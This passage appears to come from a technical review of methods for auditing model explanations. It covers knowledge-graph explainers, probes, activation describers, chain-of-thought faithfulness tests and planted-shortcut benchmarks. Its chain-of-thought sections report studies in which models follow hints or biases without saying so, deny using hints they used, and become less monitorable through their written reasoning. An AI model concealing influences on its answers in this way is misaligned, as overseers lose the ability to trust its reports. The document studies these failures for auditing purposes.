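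The regression can also drop a relevant fact because another fact gives the same information. LinkLogic's explanations included about as many paths for large families as for small ones, even though each additional sibling provided more evidence. A sibling included in an explanation may be no more important than the ones left out.

LinkLogic explained the prediction that Edith Frank was Anne Frank's parent by citing a marriage between Anne and her sister Margot. The dataset contains no such marriage. LinkLogic can cite any relationship that the model scores as plausible, whether or not it is in the graph.

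FB13 has no relation for siblings. Kumar-Singh and colleagues suggest that the model used "spouse" instead, since both relations are symmetric. The explanations for 10 of the 895 predictions wrongly treated people as spouses in this way. When the researchers added 4,130 sibling facts and retrained the model, it correctly treated 6 of the 10 pairs as siblings.

This fits their hypothesis, but ten cases are few, and there may be a simpler explanation. Spouses often share a home and children, and siblings often share a home and parents, so the model may have given a high "spouse" score to any two people with many connections in common. In either case, "spouse" in this explanation doesn't mean spouse. The same could be true of "friend" in the Mandela argument, if the model learned that relation as a general link between celebrities. An auditor should look up every cited fact, and a false one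 can be a clue to what the model has learned.

### Reading a profession with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's internal numbers. For the Mandela argument, an auditor could use one to find out whether Campbell's embedding carries Campbell's profession:

1. Collect the embeddings of people in the graph with a listed profession, and label each person as an actor or not.
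2. Train the classifier on 80% of them, leaving Campbell out.
3. Test it on the other 20%, then apply it to Campbell.

A common choice is logistic regression, which calculates

P(actor) = σ(w · e + b)

where e is the person's embedding, w and b are learned weights, and σ again gives a value between 0 and 1. The classifiers in step one that recovered people's occupations from their embeddings were probes of this kind.

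If 20% of the people are actors, a probe with 82% accuracy has found almost nothing, because always answering "not an actor" would be right 80% of the time.

Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is 1 for actors and 0 for everyone else, and the second measures fame. A probe can read the profession from the first number without a single error. But if the model scores the Mandela argument as

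0 × (first number) + 3 × (second number)

then changing Campbell's first number from 1 to 0 has no effect on the score. The profession is in the embedding because the model needs it for other questions, such as what Campbell's own profession is.

A failed probe isn't conclusive either, since the embedding may hold the profession in a form too complicated for a simple classifier to read.

To test whether the model uses the profession, the auditor can move Campbell's embedding against the direction w until the probe no longer classifies Campbell as an actor, and then score the Mandela argument again. If the score falls much further than after a random change of the same size, the model probably uses something along that direction, though it may not be the profession. If most actors in the data are famous, w will partly measure fame, and the test can't separate the two. The auditor could reduce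 this problem by training the probe only on celebrities, both actors and non-actors.

### From similar embeddings to readable patterns

With a probe, the auditor has to suspect in advance that the profession matters. Wehner, Iliopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *From Latent to Lucid*, present a method called KGEPrisma that searches for the pattern instead. It relies on the fact that entities with similar embeddings tend to have similar surroundings in the graph. For Jessel, it would work like this:

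1. Find the training facts whose embeddings are closest to that of "Jessel, profession, actor".
2. Keep the pairs of entities that the relation "profession" connects, and make a false pair from each by replacing one member with a random entity.
3. Record the patterns around every pair, with types in place of names, such as "the person has a spouse with this profession".
4. Train a simple model to tell the true pairs from the false ones, and see which patterns help it most.
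5. Fill in the names for the case at hand.

If the pattern about spouses ranked first, the explanation would read "Jessel was married to Andrews, and Andrews was an actor". This includes the fact that LinkLogic left out, and the pattern itself shows the regularity behind it. Wehner and colleagues give the example of a prediction that the virus SARS-CoV-2 enters cells through the ACE2 receptor. The explanation is that the virus has a spike protein and is related to SARS-CoV-1, which uses its own spike protein to bind to ACE2. A reader can follow this without knowing anything else about the graph.

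Wehner and colleagues report that these explanations were more faithful than those of existing methods, but the patterns come from the graph around similar entities, and none of the five steps checks whether the prediction would change without them. The random replacements also make step 4 rather easy, because many of the false pairs will be nonsense, such as a person whose profession is Boston. A pattern can rule these out just by showing that "actor" is a profession. It would be safer to draw the replacements from other professions, as R2D2's developers did for their false triples.

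### Asking a second model to describe the first

A large language model computes lists of numbers, called activations, at every layer for each piece of text it processes, so an auditor cannot look up a single embedding for Campbell. A probe can read one property at a time from these activations. *LatentQA* proposes a more flexible tool, a second language model trained to answer open-ended questions about the activations of the first. An auditor could ask it "What does the model know about this person?" and get an answer in ordinary sentences.

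But the describing model can also draw on facts from its own training. If the activations let it identify the text as being about Naomi Campbell, it can output "She is an actor" even if the first model never learned this. The auditor would then have a sensible premise that came from the describing model rather than the first model.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, used two methods to test whether this happens. LIT is the trained describer from *LatentQA*. Patchscopes needs no training and inserts a single activation into the describer's processing. The describer was a copy of the model under study, which was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in most experiments.

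They began with questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. LIT answered 64% correctly on average and Patchscopes 38%. The same language model also got 64% when given only the original text and the question, without activations. So a high score on these questions is no evidence that a describer has extracted anything from the activations beyond what is in the text.

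The activations contain the input text. Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the text from them, then answered the questions from the reconstruction alone. This gave 82% accuracy on currencies, compared with 79% for LIT, and the results were similar on most of the other topics. A describer could therefore recover the text and answer from its own knowledge.

For a stricter test, they invented people with six attributes each, including a country and a favourite food, and trained the target model on their biographies. In one version, the attributes fitted stereotypes about the names. In another, the researchers shuffled the attributes so that the names no longer gave any clue. In the last, both the names and the attributes were made up. These are the accuracies for country of origin:

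| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Attributes shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Made-up names and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 72% accuracy does not show that LIT can read what the target model has learned, because it nearly vanished when names stopped predicting countries. Given activations from the model trained on the shuffled biographies, the describers matched the original, stereotyped answers more often than the answers that model had learned. They were relying on a correlation between names and countries, the kind of shortcut an auditor might be using them to find.

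The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence, because a describer may be unable to name a country that was missing from its training data. So Li and colleagues also trained the describer on made-up people. LIT's accuracy rose to an average of 24% over the six attributes when the target model had been trained on such people too, and to 27% when it had not. With ten or fewer possible answers per attribute, some of this could be lucky guessing, but the guesses would still come from what the describer learned in training. The study used fairly small models and mainly question-answering tasks, so larger describers may do better.

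### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train describers in another way. One copy of a language model describes an activation, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

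where h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains that it counts a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, because nobody can check directly what an activation means. The descriptions in the study allowed the second copy to recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

A description that came only from the describer's general knowledge would do badly at this. But many descriptions contained false claims about the text the model had just read, and the rate of false claims barely changed during training. A description of a text on Korean history might name a king whom the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and so were claims repeated at several neighbouring points in the text. If descriptions of the Campbell argument contained "celebrity"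 at ten points and "actor" at one, "celebrity" would be the safer premise.

The rebuilding step also lets researchers test whether the model uses the information in a description. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions noted that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. The researchers took a description that mentioned this reward, changed "reward" to "penalty", and rebuilt an activation from each version. They then added the difference between the two to the model's activations. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random change, so the description had picked out something that affected the answer.

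In another case, descriptions led the researchers to a fault in the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the user's first language were Russian. This suggested that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. The researchers then found such examples in the training data.

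In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that it is becoming more urgent for Anthropic to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using descriptions of activations to form hypotheses, then checking the hypotheses with other methods, even if those methods require more resources.

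## Testing the reasons a language model writes

A language model can write out its own reasons, including premises like the ones missing from the Campbell argument. These reasons can be sensible and complete even when something else led to the answer. A bank clerk who reads "the credit score is too low" has no cause to look further, even if the model would have approved a better-written application with the same score.

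Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called chain of thought. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought. In about 22% of them, and in 14 of the 35 on medical AI, the main claims depended on the written reasoning accurately describing how the model works.

Deleting facts from the training data and retraining, as in step two, is far too expensive for a large language model, but an auditor can edit the model's input instead. If the edit changes the answer and the written reasons do not include the edited detail, the reasons are incomplete at best.

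### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

The simplest edit is to add a hint about the answer to the prompt. Barez and colleagues recount a 2023 experiment in which Miles Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the right one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed reasons that never mentioned the position. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

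In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used more explicit hints, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning cited the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

Reasoning that relies on an unacknowledged hint can look like ordinary work. In another case that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that included 0.8 as an intermediate value and ended in 4. Analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards and produced 0.8 because that value leads to 4.

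Anthropic later reported that its newer models hardly used such hints any more, which would make the test useless. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post on work with an automated research system from Redwood Research, contradicts this. All thirty models in the rerun, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 models, still followed some wrong hints. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed 24% of the wrong hints that consisted only of an unexplained black square next to an option.

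The models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap is an artefact of the test, which uses right hints only on questions that the model got wrong without one. A model sometimes solves such a question on a second try without needing the hint. Excluding questions that the model ever solved without a hint reduced the gap to 19 points. The reasons are therefore less complete when the answer is right, which is when readers are also less likely to check them.

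The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints especially often and rarely acknowledged them. However, their developer publishes only a summary of their reasoning, and the summary may have left out a mention of the hint. Percentages from studies with different judges are not comparable. The rerun found DeepSeek-R1 much more faithful than the 2025 study had, but when an older model, Claude 3 Opus, judged the same reasoning, the result was close to the original figure.

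The result of an audit also depends on which text the auditor reads. Reasoning models produce a "thinking" text and then a separate answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which one of 12 open-weight models had followed a misleading hint. In 11.8% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in neither text, but an auditor who read only the answer would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of the cases. The gap was widest for models like GPT-OSS-120B. A rough keyword search in *Lie to Me* (2026) found mentions of hints in 93% of that model's thinking texts and in none of its answers.

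Newer models may be harder to check. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning its written reasoning is less useful for overseeing it.

### Leaving something out without hiding it

When a model uses a hint but omits it from its explanation, the omission may not be a lie. Some cases do look like lying. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and then used the hint. But *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint works as a slight bias that builds up silently over many sentences. Similarly, people who have just seen a price tag tend to guess a value near it, and may sincerely deny that the tag had any effect.

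*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. Suppose a hint leads a model to reconsider option C, and the model then finds a sound argument for C. The written argument may have determined the answer, even though it doesn't mention why the model reconsidered C.

This is a fair objection to calling all such reasoning false, but a reader who doesn't know about the hint still can't predict that the answer would change without it. Training can also make omissions more common. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising a model for certain content in its reasoning gives it an incentive to leave that content out and behave as before.

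### Searching for influences nobody suspected

A real loan application contains no hint from a Stanford professor. It contains a name, a job, a tone of voice and many other features that might sway a model, and an auditor may not think of the one that does. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search:

1. A language model reads 30 of the inputs, such as résumés, and proposes features that could influence a decision. It does not see any of the tested model's answers.
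2. Another model writes two versions of each input, one with the feature and one without. A third rates whether the versions differ in anything else that could matter, and the program drops features with too many bad pairs.
3. The tested model gives a decision and its reasons for both versions.
4. A statistical test checks whether the changed decisions went mostly in one direction.
5. A further model reads the reasons for the changed decisions and checks whether they cite the feature.

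Arcuschin and colleagues call a feature an unverbalized bias if it passes the statistical test and is cited in at most 30% of the reasons. "Bias" here means any consistent shift in decisions, fair or unfair. To save effort, the program also drops features cited in more than 30% of the model's decisions on the unedited inputs.

The test in step 4 is McNemar's test, which ignores all pairs where the two decisions agree. If b is the number of pairs in which only the version with the feature succeeded, and c is the number in which only the other version did, a common form of the test calculates

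χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

If the feature has no effect, b and c should be about equal and χ² should be small. Because the program tests dozens of features, it divides the usual significance level of 0.05 by the number tested. Otherwise, about four of every 80 irrelevant features would pass the test by chance.

To test the search, the researchers told Gemma 3 27B to favour certain loan applicants. In 40 trials they told it to keep the preference out of its reasoning, and in 40 others they told it to state the preference openly. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden preferences and correctly flagged none of the open ones. In the six it missed, step 5 had wrongly counted related words in ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the preference.

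### Spanish on a résumé

One of the unverbalized biases was QwQ-32B's preference for Spanish speakers when deciding whether to interview candidates for an IT job at Meta. The job description did not ask for any language.

A résumé under the name Aisha Williams listed experience in administration, project management and technical support. QwQ-32B rejected it because the job "likely requires direct IT experience" or technical certifications, which the résumé lacked. A second version added "Fluent in Spanish" and some experience translating documents between Spanish and English. The model approved that version, citing skills in data management, cloud databases "and bilingualism".

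The reason for the rejection sounds decisive, but it applied equally to the version that the model approved. The pair is a poor example of a silent influence, though, because the reason for the approval mentions bilingualism. Across all the changed decisions, 11.8% of the responses cited Spanish. Half of all the responses concern résumés without Spanish, where there is little to cite, so the share among the other half could be nearly 24%.

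Over 1,175 pairs of résumés, adding Spanish raised the share of approvals by 4.0 percentage points. Arcuschin and colleagues don't print the number of changed decisions, but their other figures fit b = 66 and c = 19:

- Effect: (66 − 19) ÷ 1,175 = 0.040
- Test: (47 − 1)² ÷ 85 ≈ 24.9

A value this large would occur by chance about six times in ten million. With 79 features under test, the significance threshold was about six in ten thousand.

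The preference is almost certainly real, but no single pair proves it, because the model's answers vary between runs and each version got only one run. If Spanish never hurts a candidate, chance produced all 19 reversed pairs and probably about 19 of the other 66. Nobody can tell from the printed example whether Spanish changed the decision about Williams or whether the answer would have changed anyway. An auditor who wants to explain one decision should run both versions many times.

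The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 7.7 points for the effect. This is wider than necessary because the formula treats the two sets of résumés as unrelated groups. Accounting for the pairing narrows the interval to roughly 2.5 to 5.5 points.

### What seven models left out

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The hiring task used 1,336 résumés, and the other two tasks used 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The table gives, for each feature, the number of models with an unverbalized bias towards it and the size of the effect in percentage points.

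| Feature that raised the chance of success | Hiring | Loans | University admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female name, pronoun or other sign | 5 models, 2.8–5.1 | 5 models, 1.5–2.8 | 3 models, 2.6–6.0 |
| Sign of a racial or ethnic minority | 5 models, 2.7–5.1 | 2 models, 2.0–6.0 | 4 models, 2.6–5.8 |
| Minority religion | – | 1 model, 3.7 | – |
| Fluent Spanish | 1 model, 4.0 | – | – |
| English without errors | – | 3 models, 2.1–4.8 | – |
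| Formal tone | – | 2 models, 3.3–4.4 | – |

Every gender bias favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this.

A loan application given to Claude Sonnet 4 is a clearer example of an unmentioned influence than the résumé with Spanish. The applicant was a 55-year-old janitor with an income of $156,564. When the application described the applicant as Caucasian, the model wrote that the income was "exceptionally high for a janitor", raised the possibility of fraud and rejected the loan. When it described the applicant as African American, the model wrote that the same income was "a strong income level" and approved the loan. The model gave ethnicity as a reason in only 1.7% of the responses where changing the stated ethnicity had changed the decision.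 Each reason is sensible on its own, so a reader would have to see both responses to notice the problem.

A feature marked with a dash in the table may still have had an effect. In a follow-up test on hiring, good English raised the share of approvals by 21.5 percentage points, but the model cited it in 79% of its reasons, so it didn't count as unverbalized. Living near the job had an effect of 20 points, and the model always cited it. The unverbalized effects are small partly because the search discards influences that the model names.

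This also explains why Grok 4.1 Fast had no unverbalized biases in university admission. It discussed applicants' race in 67.5% of its ordinary decisions, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But under this definition, a model cites ethnicity even when it writes that ethnicity is not a factor. Grok sometimes described demographic details as irrelevant to a loan. If such a detail shifted the decision anyway, the explanation would be false, but the program would still classify it as "verbalized".

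Training a model to reason at length did not reduce the number of unverbalized biases on the loan task. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct share a base model, but only QwQ-32B had this training. For each model, the program discarded about 97% of the influential features because the model cited them in its reasons, which left three unverbalized biases.

### When an edit changes more than one thing

It is hard to change one feature of a text and nothing else. The quality check in step 2 removed 42% of the proposed features for this reason. For example, shortening a résumé also removed achievements, so a preference for long résumés could be a reasonable preference for more information. The program varied a school's prestige by swapping a bachelor's degree from Harvard for an associate degree from a community college, which also changed the level of the degree.

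The check is fairly lenient, since a feature passes if 75% of its sampled pairs are acceptable. The Spanish edits passed, although some also added work experience, such as translating technical documents or teaching bilingual classes. The experience may have influenced the model more than the language did.

Even a clean edit can carry more than one meaning. Adding Spanish to a candidate's skills, for example, may also suggest that the candidate is Hispanic. To separate the effect of language skill from that of perceived ethnicity, Arcuschin and colleagues added French, German or Mandarin instead and compared the results on 200 pairs per language for each of four models. Spanish raised approvals by 3.5 to 5 points. French and German had effects between −2.5 and +2 points, and Mandarin had a large effect on only one model. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that ethnic or cultural associations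 probably play a part.

This is weak evidence about the original finding, because none of the effects was significant after correction for multiple tests and QwQ-32B was not among the four models. An innocent explanation is also possible, since Spanish is more useful than German to many employers in the United States. A sharper test would vary the language and the name independently, and check whether Spanish helps an applicant named Gonzalez as much as one named Sullivan.

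The preference may be legitimate if Spanish is useful in the job, and Arcuschin and colleagues leave that judgement to the user. But the explanation is still at fault for leaving the preference out. An employer who wants Spanish speakers should be able to see in the stated reasons that Spanish counted, and so should a rejected candidate who speaks Spanish but left it off the résumé.

The search can find only candidates that the first model proposes. It also misses reasons that cite a stand-in for a feature, such as a hobby more common among men. An auditor who knows the field should add candidates by hand, which the program allows.

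### Questions with the shortcut removed

An explanation can also describe steps the model never took. Barez and colleagues report that when Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying a digit. Its internal activity showed that it had also used something like a memorised table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60.

The shortcut for factual questions is often an association between names. For example, a model asked "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" can answer "the United States" immediately and then explain that Johansson was born in 1984 and that the 1984 Games were in Los Angeles. Every step is true, but Johansson's name appears near "United States" in so many texts that the model could have guessed the answer from the name alone.

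Researchers test what a model can do without such clues by writing questions whose answers can't be guessed from the names or the words that usually accompany them. They also make the model answer immediately, without written reasoning, so it has to combine the facts internally. If it fails, it probably doesn't combine facts to answer the easier questions either, even if its explanation describes doing so.

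In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built such questions from chains of facts in Wikidata. They removed any chain in which two non-adjacent entities were directly linked, or in which an entity's name contained the name of a later one. They used a chain only if the model being tested could answer a separate question about each fact. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered 37% to 64% of the two-step questions correctly, and at most 12% of those with four or more steps. So a model can answer a question about each fact in a four-step explanation and still be unable to connect the first fact to the last without writing the steps down.

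The filter probably misses some shortcuts. Wikidata is incomplete, so two names can appear together in thousands of texts without being linked there. The paper also gives no results for unfiltered chains, which would show how much the shortcuts had helped.

Testing a model on invented facts rules out associations from earlier training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including Llama 3 8B, on made-up facts and asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were made up but sometimes succeeded when one was real. Detkov and colleagues instead put the facts in the prompt, under invented names and mixed with decoys, and accuracy was at least 94% for up to three steps. An auditor can test a single explanation the same way by replacing the names in the question, supplying the cited facts, and checking whether the answer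 still follows from them.

Recent models do better on these questions. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, a post from January 2026, uses questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. A model that always gave the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also answered 34% of the three-step questions correctly. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. The Gemini figures are a little uncertain because its reasoning can't be switched off, so the test used a workaround to suppress it.

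Gemini's 60% also depended on following the question with the numbers from 1 to 300, which have nothing to do with elements or Tesla. Without them, it got 46% right. Extra text can therefore help a model reach an answer even when the text contains none of the reasoning, so a model's written steps may improve its answers and still be useless as an explanation.

Testing the reasons a model writes will matter more as models depend less on written reasoning. According to OpenAI's disclosure, quoted by Davies and Bearman, the range of tasks that GPT-6 Astra can complete without any written reasoning "is greatly expanded". If a model can solve a problem without writing out steps, the steps it does write are weaker evidence of how it solved the problem, and an auditor has more reason to edit the input and see how the output changes.

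## Step four: plant a known correlation and see whether the explanation reveals it

If an explanation shows no shortcut, either the model has none or the method missed one. An auditor can't tell which on real data, because nobody knows the model's true shortcuts. Suppose 30% of models in some field rely on a shortcut, and an explanation method reveals it in only three out of ten of those models. Even if the method never raises a false alarm, an explanation that shows no shortcut lowers the probability of one only from 30% to 23% (0.21 ÷ 0.91).

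To find out how much a method misses, one can plant a shortcut and look for it:

1. Choose a feature that has no bearing on the task, and add it to training examples that share one particular answer.
2. Retrain the model.
3. Add the feature to new cases and confirm that the model's answer changes to the planted one.
4. Run the explanation method on these cases and count how often it cites the feature.
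5. Repeat this with a clean model, trained on data where the feature is equally common but unrelated to the answer.

For an argument like the one about Mandela, an auditor could invent a person, make this person a friend of 200 actors in the training data, and retrain the model. If the model then classifies lawyers and nurses as actors once they are given this friend, a good explanation method should cite the friendship. In the clean version of the data, the invented person has 200 friends chosen at random, and a method that still cites the friendship is raising a false alarm.

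Kelpie's removal test checks whether the facts an explanation cites matter. A planted test works in the opposite direction, checking whether the explanation cites a fact that is known to matter. The third step is essential because if the model ignored the planted fact, the explanation method would be right to leave it out.

### Extra links in a citation graph

In *BAGEL*, Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) ran such a test on graph neural networks, which describe each entity by repeatedly combining its features with those of its neighbours. The models had to predict the label of each research paper in Cora and CiteSeer, two networks of papers linked by citations.

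The researchers took papers that a model had misclassified and linked each one to ten training papers with the same true label. These links, which they call decoys, increase homophily around the paper. The researchers then retrained the model and kept only the papers that it now classified correctly. With GCN, a standard type of network, they kept 79 of 88 papers on Cora and 229 of 329 on CiteSeer.

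They scored each explanation by precision (the share of its papers that are decoys) and recall (the share of the decoys it includes). Most explanations contained 20 papers, of which at most ten could be decoys, so their precision could not exceed 0.5. Recall is therefore easier to interpret, and the table gives it for GCN as the average number of decoys found out of ten.

| Method | Cora | CiteSeer |
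|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 8.4 | 9.4 |
| Gradient | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| PGM-Explainer | 2.2 | 3.4 |

GNNExplainer searches for a small part of the graph that preserves as much information as possible about the prediction. The three gradient methods measure how much small changes to each input would change the output. PGM-Explainer fits a simpler model to the predictions around one paper.

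Rathee and colleagues give no figure for random guessing, but we can estimate it. The model classifies each paper using roughly 100 papers around it, so 20 picked at random would include about two decoys. By that estimate, SmoothGrad and PGM-Explainer were barely better than chance on Cora, and all three gradient methods were worse than chance on CiteSeer.

The test has no clean control. A method that favours new or unusual links would do well even if the model ignored those links. The researchers also changed the links of all the misclassified papers at once, so some papers may have changed label because of other papers' decoys, or just because of the retraining. Removing one paper's decoys and checking whether the error returns would settle this. Rathee and colleagues advise using the test with care, because planting a correlation that changes a model's decision is not always easy.

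Finding decoys also doesn't make a method reliable elsewhere. GNNExplainer did worst in another test, which used film reviews converted into graphs of words. When GCN received only the words GNNExplainer had selected, its score for the original answer fell by 0.56 on average, compared with 0.02 for words selected by the plain gradient method.

### Tags, stripes and blur

The decoy test counts planted links automatically, but a person reading an explanation has to recognise a shortcut without a list to check it against. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models to estimate children's developmental stage from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and identify dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background in the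 training images of one class.

They checked that each model used the plant by calculating

score = P(model predicts the planted class with the signal added, given that it predicted another class without it)

A model with a score above 0.85 counted as relying on the signal. A clean model had to score below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

They tested three kinds of explanation:

- **Heat maps** mark the pixels that most affect the output.
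- **Concept scores** measure how sensitive the output is to a concept that the user defines with example images, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag".
- **Training-image rankings** list the training images that most influenced the output for a given image.

To compare heat maps, they used a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the hospital tag and the plain gradient method:

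| Comparison | Hands | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Model that uses the tag, on tagged images, against an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Clean model, on tagged images, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Model that uses the tag against clean model, on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.42 |

The fairly good results in the first row don't show that heat maps work on a visible signal, because the clean models' maps marked the tag almost as clearly for hands and more clearly for dogs. Someone who saw the tag highlighted could easily blame a model that doesn't use it. For the blurred background, similarity to the ideal map was only 0.21 on hand X-rays, so the maps largely missed that signal.

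The last row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give such a user no reliable warning. This is probably right, but the numbers don't clearly support it. On their scale, 0.37 is weak similarity, so the two models' maps differed a good deal. But two clean models might differ just as much, and the study doesn't report that comparison. In any case, a user with only one model has nothing to compare its maps with.

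Concept scores exposed the tag and the stripes without false alarms, but only if the user thought to test for them. They missed the blur even when the user tested for it. If the user tested only medical concepts such as "wrist", the models with a planted shortcut looked the same as the clean ones. The researchers also tried segmenting images automatically so that a program could propose the concepts. This isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and didn't work for stripes or blur.

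Training-image rankings had a similar limitation. If the model relied on the tag, the top-ranked images for a tagged image included more tagged ones, but the user had to choose a tagged image and notice what the top-ranked images had in common. The share of top-ranked images from the correct class, which is often used to measure the quality of these rankings, even improved when the model used the shortcut.

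### Would people reject the model?

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Not told, clean model | Not told, planted shortcut | Told, clean model | Told, planted shortcut |
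|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who knew about possible signals and had concept scores rejected the faulty model. The researchers conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who didn't know what to look for. That conclusion is slightly too strong for heat maps and concept scores, because uninformed participants who had them rated the faulty model 3, one point lower than the clean one. That rating might be enough to make someone investigate further, though it isn't a rejection. Participants who had training images gave both models a median rating of 3, whether or not they knew about possible signals.

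### Clues that a person can't see

People can overlook evidence of a shortcut in an explanation. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained models to classify simple shapes. For each of three planted signals (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 models with the signal and 100 without it. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation whether it came from a model with the shortcut, and tested it on explanations from models left out of its training.

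On one dataset, the classifier used heat maps to recognise the faulty models at least 98% of the time. It succeeded even with images that lacked the signal and belonged to other classes, where a person would see nothing odd in the map. On the other dataset, its accuracy with heat maps ranged from 72% to 83% and was lowest for noise.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity measures in the earlier study. They made an ideal heat map and one of pure random noise. On the measure for known signals, the ideal map scored 1 and the noise scored 0.965. Their classifier separated the two much better. It was 82% accurate on ideal maps and 51% accurate on noise, where guessing gives 50%.

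The classifier learned from 70 models with the same shortcut and 70 without it. But an auditor who has a single model with an unsuspected shortcut has no such collection, and a classifier trained to detect reliance on stripes may not detect reliance on hospital tags.

### Networks that output their own explanation

In a self-explaining graph neural network, an extractor selects a small part of the graph as the explanation, and a classifier makes the prediction from that part alone. This design might seem to guarantee that the explanation is faithful.

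*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) shows that several popular designs are trained to find something weaker. If such a network is always right and its extractor either fully includes or fully excludes each link, training favours the smallest part of the graph that still produces the same answer. The paper calls this a trivial explanation.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are all friends with one another. One model answers "yes" if the graph contains at least one friendship, and another answers "yes" only if everyone has a friend. Both answer "yes" here, and both would still answer "yes" if the graph contained only Ann, Ben and their friendship. The two models therefore give the same explanation although they follow different rules.

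A formal alternative, called a prime implicant explanation, must also preserve the answer when one adds back any other part of the original graph. The friendship between Ann and Ben still suffices for the first model but not for the second, because adding Cal without any friendships would change the second model's answer to "no". The second model's explanation therefore has to include two friendships that together cover all three people, which shows that the models differ.

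Trivial explanations can also point to the wrong person. If only Ann and Ben are friends, the second model outputs "no" because Cal has no friends. But "Ann" alone is a valid trivial explanation, since Ann has no friends in a graph that contains only her.

They can also score badly on faithfulness. Azzolin and colleagues require a faithful explanation to be both sufficient and necessary. In the triangle of friends, deleting the friendship between Ann and Ben doesn't change the first model's answer, because two friendships remain, so the explanation gets a faithfulness score of zero. This doesn't mean that the friendship is irrelevant. It is redundant, like the fact that could be removed without changing the answer that Penarth is in Wales.

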